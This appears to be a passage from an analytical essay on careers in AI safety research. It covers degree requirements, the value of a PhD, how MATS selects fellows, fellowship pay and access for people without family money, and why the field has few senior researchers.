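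On this evidence, most places should still go to people who can run experiments on models. The field could add some people from the scarce disciplines without losing much, but changing the MATS multiplier alone wouldn't achieve this. The multiplier measures how far an applicant's experience is from the work of the available mentors, so a psychologist would count as having direct experience if a mentor were running a project on human reviewers. Programmes that want psychologists have to recruit mentors for them first, or pair them with AI safety researchers who are willing to work outside their own subject, as PIBBSS does.

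## Degrees, dropouts and how organisations choose whom to hire

When the large AI companies advertise for safety researchers, they describe the technical skills they want at length, and where they mention a degree, they usually accept equivalent experience instead. Fellowships also admit some people who have never been to university. It is less clear whether any of these organisations can predict who will be good at the work, and most of the evidence on that comes from MATS.

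### What employers ask for

Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for a team that, among other things, creates misaligned models to study them. Candidates need no formal credentials, but the same page requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience". This is probably standard wording, since Anthropic uses the same sentence to recruit training infrastructure engineers. The team mostly looks for significant experience in software or machine-learning engineering and some experience of empirical AI research, and it holds all interviews in Python.

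Anthropic's general careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, reports that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no machine-learning experience when they joined, and "plenty" never went to college. These are round figures for all technical staff, so the safety teams could differ considerably. Still, half is far more than the roughly 15% of MATS fellows who have PhDs. Part of the gap is due to age, since a 27-year-old fellow may still do a PhD, but people with doctorates also seem to do well in a hiring process that doesn't require one.

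OpenAI's preferences vary even between teams that do similar work. OpenAI asks applicants for *Researcher, Alignment* to have a PhD or equivalent research experience in computer science, cognitive science or a similar field. Its advert for *Researcher, Alignment Science* mentions no degree, but lists competitive programming and mathematics contests among the ways to show a strong record in solving technical problems. Most people who enter such contests are under 22, though OpenAI also accepts systems work or similarly rigorous projects, which an older engineer is more likely to have. For *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, OpenAI seeks at least two years in AI safety and a "Ph.D. or other degree".

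Google DeepMind generally requires more for more senior jobs. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software or machine learning. *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) requires the same degree or equivalent experience, plus two years of experience. *Research Scientist, Alignment* requires a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience. *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) also requires six years of experience and at least one scientific publication.

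Whoever reads the application presumably decides what counts as "equivalent", except when a foreign applicant needs a visa. The H-1B, the main American work visa for skilled staff, generally requires a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and under immigration rules three years of skilled work can replace each missing year of university. A self-taught 22-year-old from abroad would need about 12 years of such work. Anthropic sponsors visas but says it can't do so for every role and candidate. Flexible degree requirements therefore matter most to people who already have the right to work where the company hires.

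Nonprofits and governments also employ people without doctorates. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* profiles Cody Rushing, who worked with Redwood Research on AI control while he was a computer science undergraduate in Texas. It also profiles Joseph Bloom, the head of model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, whose listed qualification is a double degree in computational biology and statistics. MATS picked them to advertise its programme, so their profiles don't show how common such hires are.

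### Is a PhD worth the time?

If few safety jobs strictly require a PhD, the case for doing one depends on what it teaches. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave recommends a PhD to people who want to become research leads, who decide what a team should work on. He thinks the alternatives usually train them much worse. He also suspects many complaints about PhDs are really about open-ended research, which is frustrating anywhere. Gleave did a PhD and enjoyed it, so his experience may be better than most.

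Kidd broadly agrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that staying in academia through a bachelor's degree and a PhD is a strong option for many people, because fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. Most of the people he considers good at starting new research directions spent years on a science PhD. He named Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as exceptions, but both had spent years at MIRI, which gave them a long research apprenticeship.

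*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, which is a long time for anyone who expects powerful AI soon. It adds that supervisors have many students and may not be experts in a student's topic, whereas managers at companies and nonprofits usually check in more often. It also describes machine learning and AI safety as "very non-credentialist", meaning that employers care more about good work than degrees. The job advertisements mostly support this, though Anthropic's staff figures suggest that a PhD is still useful.

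The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Gleave doesn't think most people in AI safety should do a PhD, and he advises anyone who wants to be a strong contributor to experiments to join a good team as a research engineer. The critic concedes that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. They disagree mainly about future research leads, and how much those people would lose by doing a PhD depends on AI timelines.

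In the comments on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one commenter argued that nobody should wait five years to start research when transformative AI might arrive in one year or in nine. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could be worth doing if it made someone's research three times as good but left them half as long to do it. A further comment pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time on research, so a student who works on AI safety isn't waiting to start.

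These arguments fit into the same model as the earlier comparison of recruits, in which *h* is the chance each year that useful human work on AI safety stops being possible. Suppose a 22-year-old can start a job now or do a five-year PhD first, and will retire at 65 either way. Let *s* be the share of their expected useful years that comes after the PhD, and *r* the value of a year of research during the PhD compared with a year in the job. The PhD breaks even if it multiplies the value of every later year by

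*m* = (1 − *r*(1 − *s*)) / *s*

| Value of research during the PhD | *h* = 0 | *h* = 1% | *h* = 10% | *h* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*r* = 0) | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 4.21 |
| Half as much as in a job (*r* = 0.5) | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 2.61 |

With long timelines, even a modest improvement in later work justifies the PhD. At 25% a year, a threefold improvement is enough only if the thesis is useful to AI safety, so topic and supervisor matter a great deal. At 10%, later work has to be between a third and two-thirds better. The 10% column is close to the forecasts Kidd uses for planning. In January 2026 he expected human-level AI in about 2033, with a 20% chance of it by 2028, which roughly matches a constant risk of about 9% a year. Human researchers might still be useful for some time after such a system arrives, which would strengthen the case for the PhD.

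The model also assumes that the person in the job never improves. They would learn a lot in five years, especially from a good mentor, so *m* has to be the PhD's advantage over that training. Nobody has measured that advantage, but threefold looks optimistic. Based on the table, I think someone with a good supervisor and a relevant topic can reasonably start a PhD unless their timelines are very short, and someone with neither should look for a job.

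A five-year PhD is also easier to leave than its length suggests. In the LessWrong post *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, bilalchughtai (2024) encouraged people who had finished programmes such as MATS or ARENA and had no immediate plans to apply, because applying takes fairly little effort and a student can leave if something better comes up. Leaving might upset the supervisor and make things harder for other people in AI safety, but a student who quits after a year has lost at most that year. People who miss the application deadlines, many of which fall in mid-December, have to wait for the next round.

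### How MATS chose its tenth cohort

The formula MATS used to score applicants for summer 2026 did not score degrees separately, though a PhD presumably helps an applicant score well on research skills. Before the scoring, applicants chose one or more of five tracks, and a language model removed those clearly below a minimum standard. About 2,200 people applied. The central review passed about 600 of them to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

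The figure of 600 seems to leave out people who reached the mentors in other ways. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791 applicants who reached them on the empirical track alone, including 133 whom a language model recommended for particular mentors and 14 with very high coding test scores. Without those two groups, about 640 remain.

The next table divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. The numbers of people come from the published percentages.

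| Score | Applicants | Reached mentors | Ranked by at least one mentor | Share ranked, of those who reached mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 55 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 105 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 194 | 28 | 14% |
| Top fifth | 338 | 337 | 97 | 29% |

Mentors clearly preferred applicants with high scores. However, 260 people in the bottom three-fifths reached mentors, although the commentary on the table says such people "essentially never" did. Mentors ranked 22 of them, 15% of everyone they ranked on this track, so MATS would have lost some people whom mentors wanted if it had relied on the central score alone.

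MATS measures the score's accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 across all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The higher figure is misleading because the score itself kept many applicants from reaching the mentors, who then could not rank them.

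MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at the 14 applicants who reached mentors because of their coding test after failing the central review, and concludes that these exceptions "added clear value". Mentors ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants. This is a poor comparison because the two groups had very different scores. On a scale from 0 to 4, the exceptions averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for everyone who reached the mentors. The 14 lowest-scoring regular entrants averaged 0.06, far below the 1.78 average for rejected applicants. Scores that low look more like incomplete applications or data errors than borderline candidates.

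It is fairer to compare the exceptions with everyone who reached the mentors. Mentors ranked 19% of that whole group and five of the 14 exceptions (36%). If each exception had a 19% chance of being ranked, five or more would be ranked about one time in ten. The coding test may well find people whom the rubrics miss, but 14 people are too few to show it.

Results for Neel Nanda's trainees also raise doubts about the score. Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, selects trainees himself, based on a ten-hour research project. Of those who applied to the tenth cohort, nine passed the central review and 14 failed it. Mentors ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%). Nanda may have done much of the ranking himself, in which case the result mostly shows that he likes people he has already trained. Ratings of the same people by other mentors who didn't know who had trained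 them would be more informative.

### Can applications predict good research?

Mentors' rankings show whom they want before the work starts. For earlier cohorts, MATS also has the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme for research execution, skill in the subject, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in these ratings can be explained by application data.

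| Cohort | Fellows in the analysis | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

The figure is below 25% only in cohort 7, although the summary of these results lists it as below 25% in every cohort. The features included the coding test, level of education and, from cohort 8, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence.

Two problems distort the figures, in opposite directions. The first is that MATS measured each model's fit on the same fellows it used to build the model, which makes the figures too high. With enough inputs, a model tested this way will seem to explain something even if the inputs are meaningless. The models for cohorts 8 and 9 seem to have had at least seven inputs, and seven random numbers would on average explain about 11% of the variance among 67 people and 13% among 55. In cohort 7, three random numbers would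 explain about 5%, so the 8% there is barely better than chance.

The figures are too low because of range restriction. Nobody rated the applicants whom MATS rejected, so the analysis covers only people who got in. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with research performance among all applicants, so that it explains 25% of the variance. If a programme admits only the top 5% on the test, the spread of scores among the admitted fellows is about 37% as wide as among all applicants, while luck, mentors and projects vary as much as before. Among the fellows, the correlation falls to about 0.21 and the test explains only 4% of the variance, even though it worked well for selecting them.

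MATS doesn't select on one test, so the correction for its data is smaller than in this example and hard to work out. The true figures could be higher or lower than the published ones. The analysis concludes that application data can help identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is "largely guesswork". That seems right, because much depends on things an application can't show, such as whether a fellow and a mentor get on.

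Range restriction also affects a comparison between MATS's central score and a test that Anthropic designed for applicants to its mentors. MATS found almost no relationship between the two among the 87 people who took the test, with a correlation of 0.05 and a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.26. If those 87 had been the top 5% of applicants by MATS's score, a correlation of 0.5 in the whole pool would have shown up as about 0.21, which is within that margin. The result is worrying for MATS but doesn't prove that the score is useless.

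Applications may also be a poor guide to how useful degrees are. MATS found no feature, including education, that strongly predicted mentors' ratings in all three cohorts. But someone without a degree probably needs an unusually good project or test result to get in, while someone with a PhD may get in with an ordinary one. Admitted applicants without degrees will then be stronger in other ways, so the two groups may perform equally well even if degrees are a useful sign among applicants in general. The same selection may explain why coding test results were at best weakly related to ratings in these cohorts, since anyone admitted with a poor result had to make up for it elsewhere.

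MATS could get a better answer by giving, say, 15 places in each cohort by lottery to applicants who meet its minimum standard but whom it would normally reject. If these fellows did nearly as well as the others, the later stages of selection would be adding little. Each place would take up a mentor's time and keep out someone whose application looked stronger. But three or four cohorts would give a large enough sample to detect a big difference, and with three cohorts a year, MATS could reach that number by late 2027.

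### Leaving university early

In 2025 Forbes reported on students who had left Harvard and MIT because of AI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retells the case of Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. She told Forbes, "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

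Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety group, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving university. He argued that if AI is going to automate someone's career by the end of the decade, each year at university is a year lost from a short career. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and a critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely".

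A student who expects to die before graduating, as Blair feared, has little reason to finish a degree, whatever they do instead, while Jurković's argument applies only to a student who has useful work to go to. Blair found a job in the field, but one person's experience can't show how students who leave usually fare, and the press is less likely to cover those who looked for such work and didn't find it.

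Several people have done well without degrees. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who says he has "no academic background", became a MATS fellow and then tested GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to MATS, he later co-founded a company that built an automated system for provoking bad behaviour in models. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, has no university degree.

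Kidd regards Olah as a prodigy and told The Cognitive Revolution that people like him shouldn't let anything hold them back, but that it is fine for others to finish an undergraduate degree and do a PhD. The field was also much smaller when Olah entered it, with fewer qualified applicants for each job. Most MATS fellows without a bachelor's degree seem to be undergraduates, who can go back to university afterwards. The field has many people who haven't finished their degrees yet, but probably far fewer dropouts.

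### Finishing, taking leave or dropping out

Suppose a 20-year-old student has two years of university left and an offer of useful work in AI safety. If she finishes the degree first, she loses the first two years of that work, so the degree has to make the rest of her career more valuable. In the model used for the PhD, the break-even improvement is about 6% if *h* is 1%, 24% if it is 10% and 78% if it is 25%. On Jurković's estimate that full automation is five or six years away, two more years of university would use up at least a third of the time she has left.

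These figures assume she does nothing useful as a student, which is too pessimistic. Rushing did control research during his degree, and a student can spend the summer on a fellowship. If a year at university is worth half as much to AI safety as a year at work, the required improvements fall by half, to 3%, 12% and 39%. At 10% a year, finishing then looks reasonable for most students, particularly if they need to learn more mathematics or programming anyway. At 25%, leaving looks better if the job is as good as it seems.

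A student who leaves university for an AI safety job may later need to return. The organisation could lose its funding, or she could turn out to dislike research. Her AI timelines could also be wrong, in which case she may have 40 more years of work ahead of her, perhaps much of it for employers who care about degrees. A leave of absence lets her start work just as early as dropping out would, but keeps her place at the university. If things go badly after a year, she has delayed her degree by a year and gained some work experience.

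While a student is on leave, dropping out therefore has almost no advantage. The main exceptions are students who must keep paying fees to hold their place and those whose employer wants a longer commitment than the university allows. For others, it makes sense to decide about dropping out when the leave is about to end. By then they will know whether the employer wants to keep them and whether the work suits them, and there will be another year of evidence on which to base forecasts of AI progress.

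Universities differ in how long they hold a student's place and whether they keep financial aid available. Some readmit students who have withdrawn, which makes dropping out nearly as safe as taking leave, while others make them apply again. A student on a scholarship has more to lose than one whose parents can pay for the last two years whenever she returns. In the United States, foreign students who stop studying usually lose the right to stay on a student visa, and a work visa is harder to get without a degree. It is safer to get the university's terms of return in writing before accepting an offer.

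## Unpaid work, low pay and family money

The best-known AI safety fellowships pay reasonably well. But newcomers usually need some research experience to be accepted, and most ways of getting that experience are unpaid. This stage is much easier for someone whose parents can cover a few months' rent than for someone who has to earn it.

### What each route pays

The part-time programmes SPAR and AI Safety Camp don't pay participants. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lists no stipend, only prizes for the best work, which totalled $7,000 last year. AI Safety Camp told people who wanted to lead projects in early 2026 that it had no money for stipends and that, if a grant arrived, it could pay only people living in low-income countries. Its published budget for the next round covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but not participants' time.

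ARENA's full-time course in London pays no stipend either, but it covers housing, food, travel and visa costs. The paid programmes include LASR Labs, where teams of three or four write a paper under a supervisor, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, held at its research centre in Berkeley. Anthropic's fellowship pays the most, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for its graduate students. For MATS, the table uses the winter 2027 terms in its *Frequently asked questions*.

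| Route | Pay | Hours a week | Length | Place | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | None | A few | Several weeks | Online or on campus | No |
| AI Safety Camp | None | 10 | 14 weeks | Online | No |
| SPAR | None | 5 to 20 | 3 months | Online | No |
| ARENA | None | Full-time | 4 to 5 weeks | London | Yes |
| MATS | $1,600 a week | 40 | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | Yes |
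| LASR Labs | £15,000 in total | Full-time | 13 weeks | London | No |
| Astra | $8,400 a month | Full-time | 5 months | Berkeley | Not listed |
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 or £2,310 a week | Full-time | 4 months | Berkeley or London | Not listed |
| Independent grant | Varies | Varies | Varies | Anywhere | From the grant |

These are the latest terms each programme had advertised by autumn 2026. The figures for AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Astra come from rounds that began in January or February, and the next rounds may differ. Independent researchers usually propose their own budget to a funder, so there is no standard rate.

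At 40 hours a week, MATS pays $40 an hour, LASR Labs about £29, Astra about $48 and Anthropic about $96. MATS also provides housing and weekday meals, which narrows its gap with Astra because a room in Berkeley is expensive. Anthropic still pays far more. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the total for four months at a little more than $65,000.

Pay has been rising. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for the same number of weeks in summer 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Fall 2026)* position is advertised as formally unpaid but provides a stipend of $9,700 to $19,000 for living expenses and study.

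### When MATS cut its stipend

In summer 2023, MATS fellows received $40 an hour. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% said they would have taken part unpaid. Among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month, or about $22 an hour. For the following winter, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the grants, chose $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which 85% of the alumni would have accepted.

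MATS was short of money that winter and estimated that cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let it take about 18 more fellows. That seems slightly high. Even if the stipend were the only cost of a place, the money that paid for 63 fellows at $30 would have paid for 47 at $40, a difference of 16. It was still a real gain, and with 429 applicants, MATS could easily replace anyone who turned down the lower rate.

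The alumni were the wrong people to ask about who would be shut out, though, because anyone who couldn't live on the old stipend had never become an alumnus. MATS acknowledged this, and had heard of one person whom the lower rate had put off applying. Some of the alumni who named low figures said they had savings, other funding or a job to go back to, so their answers partly reflect how well-off they were. If 15% of a cohort of 60 couldn't have accepted $30 an hour, nine people would have been replaced, probably by people with more money.

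In summer 2026, MATS paid $15,000 for 12 weeks, or about $31 an hour. The winter 2027 rate is 28% higher, which brings the stipend back to $40 an hour, although $40 buys less than it did in 2023.

### A budget for someone without savings

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe are in their twenties, live in an American city and start with no savings. They each spend six months preparing for MATS, get a 12-week place, then wait three months for a job to start. Ben and Chloe have ordinary jobs that pay $22 an hour after tax.

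Anna's parents cover all her living costs, so she can spend 40 hours a week preparing instead of working. Ben spends $2,900 a month. He cuts his job from 40 hours a week to 25 and uses the other 15 for an online course, an unpaid project and coding practice. Chloe does the same, but she spends $3,800 a month because she also pays $900 towards a student loan and the support of relatives.

During the fellowship, each of them puts aside a fifth of the $19,200 stipend for tax and spends $200 a week on things MATS doesn't provide. Ben gives up his flat, but Chloe can't because her relatives live with her. Her rent of $1,400 a month and the $900 a month come to about $6,400 over the 12 weeks. The table shows how much each person has or owes at the end of each stage.

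| | Anna (parents pay) | Ben (no dependants) | Chloe (debt and dependants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of preparation | 1,040 | 390 | 390 |
| After six months of preparation | $0 | −$3,100 | −$8,500 |
| After the fellowship | $12,960 | $9,860 | −$1,940 |
| After three months without pay | $12,960 | $1,160 | −$13,340 |

Ben ends up slightly ahead, since the stipend repays what he borrowed and covers his costs during the gap. Chloe ends up more than $13,000 in debt. Anna has savings and has done nearly three times as much preparation as the others, which should help her get a place.

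The table assumes that all three get in, but MATS accepts only about one applicant in 20. If MATS turns them down, Anna has lost six months but no money. Ben owes $3,100 and has to go back to full-time work, where he has about $900 a month left after expenses and can clear the debt in three or four months. Chloe owes $8,500 and has only $13 a month left over when she works full-time, so she can barely pay down her debt.

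Both workers could avoid borrowing by keeping their jobs and preparing in the evenings. SPAR accepts people who can spare only five hours a week. To match his 15 hours, Ben would need to work 55 hours a week for six months, which is unpleasant but possible for a healthy person with no dependants. It probably isn't possible for Chloe if her relatives include a small child.

ARENA is harder to fit around a job. It would cover nearly all of Ben's costs in London, but he would lose five weeks of wages, or $4,400, and might still owe rent at home. He would also need an employer willing to hold his job.

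The gap after a fellowship is often less of a problem than in this example. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, with housing, and more than 80% of fellows who apply get one. Six months would pay about $46,000 before tax, enough to clear Chloe's debts. Money is therefore a fairly minor obstacle for people who get into MATS. It matters most to people still trying to become good enough to get in, who are unpaid and most of whom will fail.

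### Applying more than once

Many successful applicants don't get in the first time. About 26% of applicants to the tenth MATS cohort, in summer 2026, had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these repeat applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS. Of the 188 people mentors ranked, 86 (46%) had applied to an earlier cohort. Anyone who can afford only one attempt misses a common way in.

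It is less clear that trying again improves a person's chances. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to reapply than people who did badly, which would mean the returning applicants were stronger to begin with. The form recorded only whether someone had applied before, so MATS can't tell which returning applicants had nearly got in. They may also have learned to write a better application or done more research in the meantime.

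The MATS analysis attributes most of the difference to the early stages of selection and concludes that mentors don't treat the two groups very differently, but its figures for the empirical track show a larger relative gap at the mentor stage. About 49% of all returners reached the mentors on that track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of about 1.6. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of those returners and 14.6% of those first-timers, a ratio of about 1.8. The two groups had nearly the same average score at that point (2.51 and 2.44), which suggests that mentors liked something about the returners that the score missed. They may have valued a longer record of research or recognised the applicant's name.

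MATS made about 120 offers, which went to roughly two-thirds of the people mentors ranked. The odds are poor even for people who reapply. If a typical applicant had a 4% chance of an offer the first time and a 10% chance on each later attempt, three attempts would give about a 22% chance. Most people's chances are probably lower, because the 10% partly reflects who chooses to reapply. Applying to several programmes in the same season improves the odds and takes little extra effort.

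Application forms take little time. MATS said its summer 2026 application took one to two hours, and ARENA expects applicants to finish its form within 90 minutes. ARENA then holds a coding assessment and an interview. Tests can take much longer, and programmes rarely mention pay for them. GovAI, however, pays candidates for the remote work test in its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*.

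Waiting for a programme costs applicants more than filling in the forms. MATS closed applications for its winter programme on 6 September 2026 and planned to send offers in November for a start on 19 January, so even a successful applicant waits more than four months for the first payment. With three cohorts a year, a rejected applicant waits about four months for the next attempt. If Ben keeps up his 15 hours of preparation meanwhile, each extra round costs him about $2,100 and Chloe about $5,700. A third attempt is a reasonable risk for Anna, whose parents are paying, but a very bad one for Chloe.

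### Has anyone asked about parents?

No survey of the field appears to have reported the income, education or occupation of its members' parents. Neither AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers nor MATS's analysis of its applicants seems to have covered them. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together three surveys from 2021 and 2022, which covered topics such as career stage, employer and the continent where people went to university. The closest evidence is the poll of Atlas fellows about who was paying for university.

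In early 2021, AI Safety Support found that academics worried less about funding than people in industry did, perhaps because they already had salaries or stipends that would let them do some safety work. In another older survey, only two of 61 people said they would look for funding after an introductory course. The great majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, which usually come with pay, so the answer doesn't show that they had money of their own.

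A fellowship could easily collect better data by adding questions about parents to its application form and hiding the answers from the people who choose fellows. Asking all applicants, rather than only fellows, would show whether applicants are already well-off or whether selection favours those who are.

One cohort would probably be too small to settle the matter. Suppose 60% of applicants and 70% of fellows had a parent with a degree. With 120 fellows, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points, only slightly less than the difference between the groups. Three cohorts, which MATS could survey in a year, would reduce the margin to about five points. The survey would still miss people like Chloe who never apply, which is a reason to ask the same questions in the introductory courses.

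### Evidence from English private schools

Research on other kinds of selection can show how family money might matter in AI safety, but not how much. *Private Highs* (Blanden, Cassagneau-Francis and colleagues, 2025) compared students from private and state schools in England who had similar final exam results. Private schools charged an average of about £15,200 a year in 2022–23, and three-quarters of their pupils come from the top 30% of families by income.

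Blanden and colleagues used linked administrative records for students who took A-levels or equivalent qualifications in summer 2019 and then went to university. A-levels are the exams that largely decide university entry at 18. They ranked all the students by their results and each university course by the results of its median student, then compared the two rankings. A student at the 40th percentile who enrols in a course at the 55th is on a course 15 percentiles better than their results would predict.

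Students from private schools went to better-ranked courses than other students with the same results, at every level of achievement. The gap was largest among students with middling results, between the third and fifth tenths, where it reached up to 15 percentiles. Among the highest achievers it was about five percentiles. The gap came from the universities they attended rather than the subjects they chose.

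Blanden and colleagues found that most of the difference came from how students apply. Students in England can apply to up to five courses, before they know their results. Private-school students aimed higher, especially with their fallback choices. They may be more confident, have better advice from their schools, or have parents who can support them if a risky choice goes wrong. The data can't separate these explanations. Universities also accepted private-school students more often than other students with similar applications, though differences in teachers' predicted grades or in personal statements could account for that.

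This careful study covers a whole national cohort, but it doesn't randomly assign anyone to a school, so private-school students may differ in ways that exam results don't capture. It also provides no direct evidence about a field that recruits adults from many countries. AI safety programmes mostly recruit people with strong academic records, and the gap was smallest at the top, so the five-percentile figure is more relevant.

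The finding about applications seems the most likely to carry over to AI safety. MATS lets people apply to as many mentors as they like and reapply the next season, which favours applicants who expect to succeed or can afford to fail. Two equally able people could get different results because one applied to six mentors over three seasons and the other to one mentor once.

The study also weakens the case for treating university as a sign of ability. If students with the same results attend different universities depending on their schooling, a recruiter who gives weight to university will overrate applicants from private schools, by a lot in the middle of the range and by less at the top.

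Even a selection process that ignored class would start from an uneven pool. Blanden and colleagues cite a calculation by the Sutton Trust, a British education charity, that Oxford and Cambridge graduates are 1% of the population but hold 24% of elite jobs. They also cite research finding that children from low-income families typically lacked the test scores required by the most selective American colleges. A programme that recruits mainly at such universities will therefore draw on their uneven intake, however generous its stipend.

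None of this shows that AI safety researchers come from richer families than other researchers do. Machine-learning PhD students, the natural comparison, might come from equally rich families. Given how much unpaid work people do before getting a paid job in the field, it would be surprising if it were unusually open to people without money, but paid fellowships may offset some of this disadvantage.

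### Which remedies would help?

Higher fellowship stipends are the most visible remedy, but they come too late to help with preparation. The rise in MATS pay between summer 2026 and winter 2027 is $4,200 per fellow, or about $500,000 for a cohort of 120. The same money would cover a $3,100 shortfall like Ben's for about 160 people. MATS has other reasons to pay more, since it competes with Anthropic for fellows and wants to attract people who already have salaries. But the money would probably widen access more if it were spent earlier, on preparation.

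AI Safety Camp used to offer stipends. When raising money for its eleventh round, it offered $1,000 to each team member and $1,500 to each project leader, but only if they said it would help their work. It argued that stipends let young researchers concentrate on their projects instead of taking side jobs, and estimated that $230,000 would pay for more than 150 people. At ten hours a week for 14 weeks, $1,000 comes to about $7.10 an hour, slightly below the American federal minimum wage. The stipend would replace about a third of what Ben would earn in those hours.

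The camp didn't have the money when it opened applications for that round, and lack of money is the main objection to paying people at the start. Part-time programmes can take hundreds of people because each costs so little. If SPAR paid $1,000 to each of its 309 mentees from autumn 2025, it would need another $309,000, and without new funding it would have to shrink. Limiting the stipend to people who ask for it keeps the cost down, but some people who need it won't ask, and others will ask without needing it.

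Programmes don't need stipends to fill their places, but stipends could help them choose the best people. The most popular project at SPAR received 249 applications in autumn 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. If the strongest candidate for a project can't spend 15 unpaid hours a week on it, though, they won't apply.

Travel and housing money helps people without savings more than the same amount in wages, provided it arrives before they move. LASR Labs pays for flights, but its fellows have to rent a room in London out of their stipend, and landlords usually want a deposit before the first payment arrives. LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, offers its winter fellows £1,000 a week for about ten weeks, plus £7,000 if they move to Cambridge. Someone without savings could accept the offer if LawAI pays the £7,000 in advance.

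Part-time places would help Chloe most. MATS sometimes reduces the commitment to 20 hours a week for very strong candidates with other responsibilities, and pays them in proportion. If Chloe did this remotely and kept her own job for the other 20 hours, she would receive about $1,080 a week after tax ($640 from MATS and $440 from her job), which is $200 more than she earns now. She would also stay at home with her relatives and take on no new debt. But few employers let people halve their hours for three months, and a half-time fellow may take almost as much of a mentor's time as a full-time one while producing half the research. International fellows on the J-1 visa that MATS provides can't work part-time in the United States, though they can from their home country or Britain.

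Fully remote fellowships avoid the cost of moving and many of the visa problems. The six places in AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* were remote and paid $12,000 for eight weeks. MATS considers remote participation case by case but strongly prefers fellows to attend in person, because it thinks they learn a lot from seeing each other every day. In winter 2023–24, only five of its 63 fellows were remote throughout. Contacts made in Berkeley or London probably also lead to jobs, so remote fellows may save on rent but have a harder time finding one afterwards.

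Applicants have to request many of these arrangements as exceptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*, which pays £4,925 a month in London, is flexible on length and pay for exceptional candidates, and invites people to apply even if the standard terms don't suit them. If English students are any guide, people from well-off backgrounds are more likely to take up an offer like that. A programme could reach more people from less well-off backgrounds by advertising a fixed number of part-time and remote places, with the pay for each, so that nobody has to ask for special treatment before knowing whether it is available.

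## Why there are few senior researchers

Here, a senior researcher is someone who can choose a research direction and supervise others, whatever their age. Growth alone explains much of the shortage. McAleese estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Even if everyone from 2022 had stayed, they would account for only 36% of the 2025 FTEs, and people who joined within the last three years would account for the rest.

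### What fast growth does to experience

If a field grows at a steady rate *g* each year and nobody leaves, its size *t* years ago was its present size divided by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Everyone else has arrived since, so the share of people with less than *t* years' experience is

1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*t*)

McAleese's counts of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of 40% a year. That is probably too high, since his 2025 lists include organisations missing from the 2022 count. Kidd's figure is 25%. For comparison, the table includes a profession that grows by 5% a year.

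| Growth a year | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 5 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 39% |
| 25% | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 40% | 29% | 64% | 81% | 97% |

The field is growing so fast that it would have few senior researchers even if its training were excellent. If it has grown 25% a year, a third of the field has at least five years' experience, or about 360 of the 1,100 FTEs. If it has grown 40% a year, under a fifth does, or about 200.

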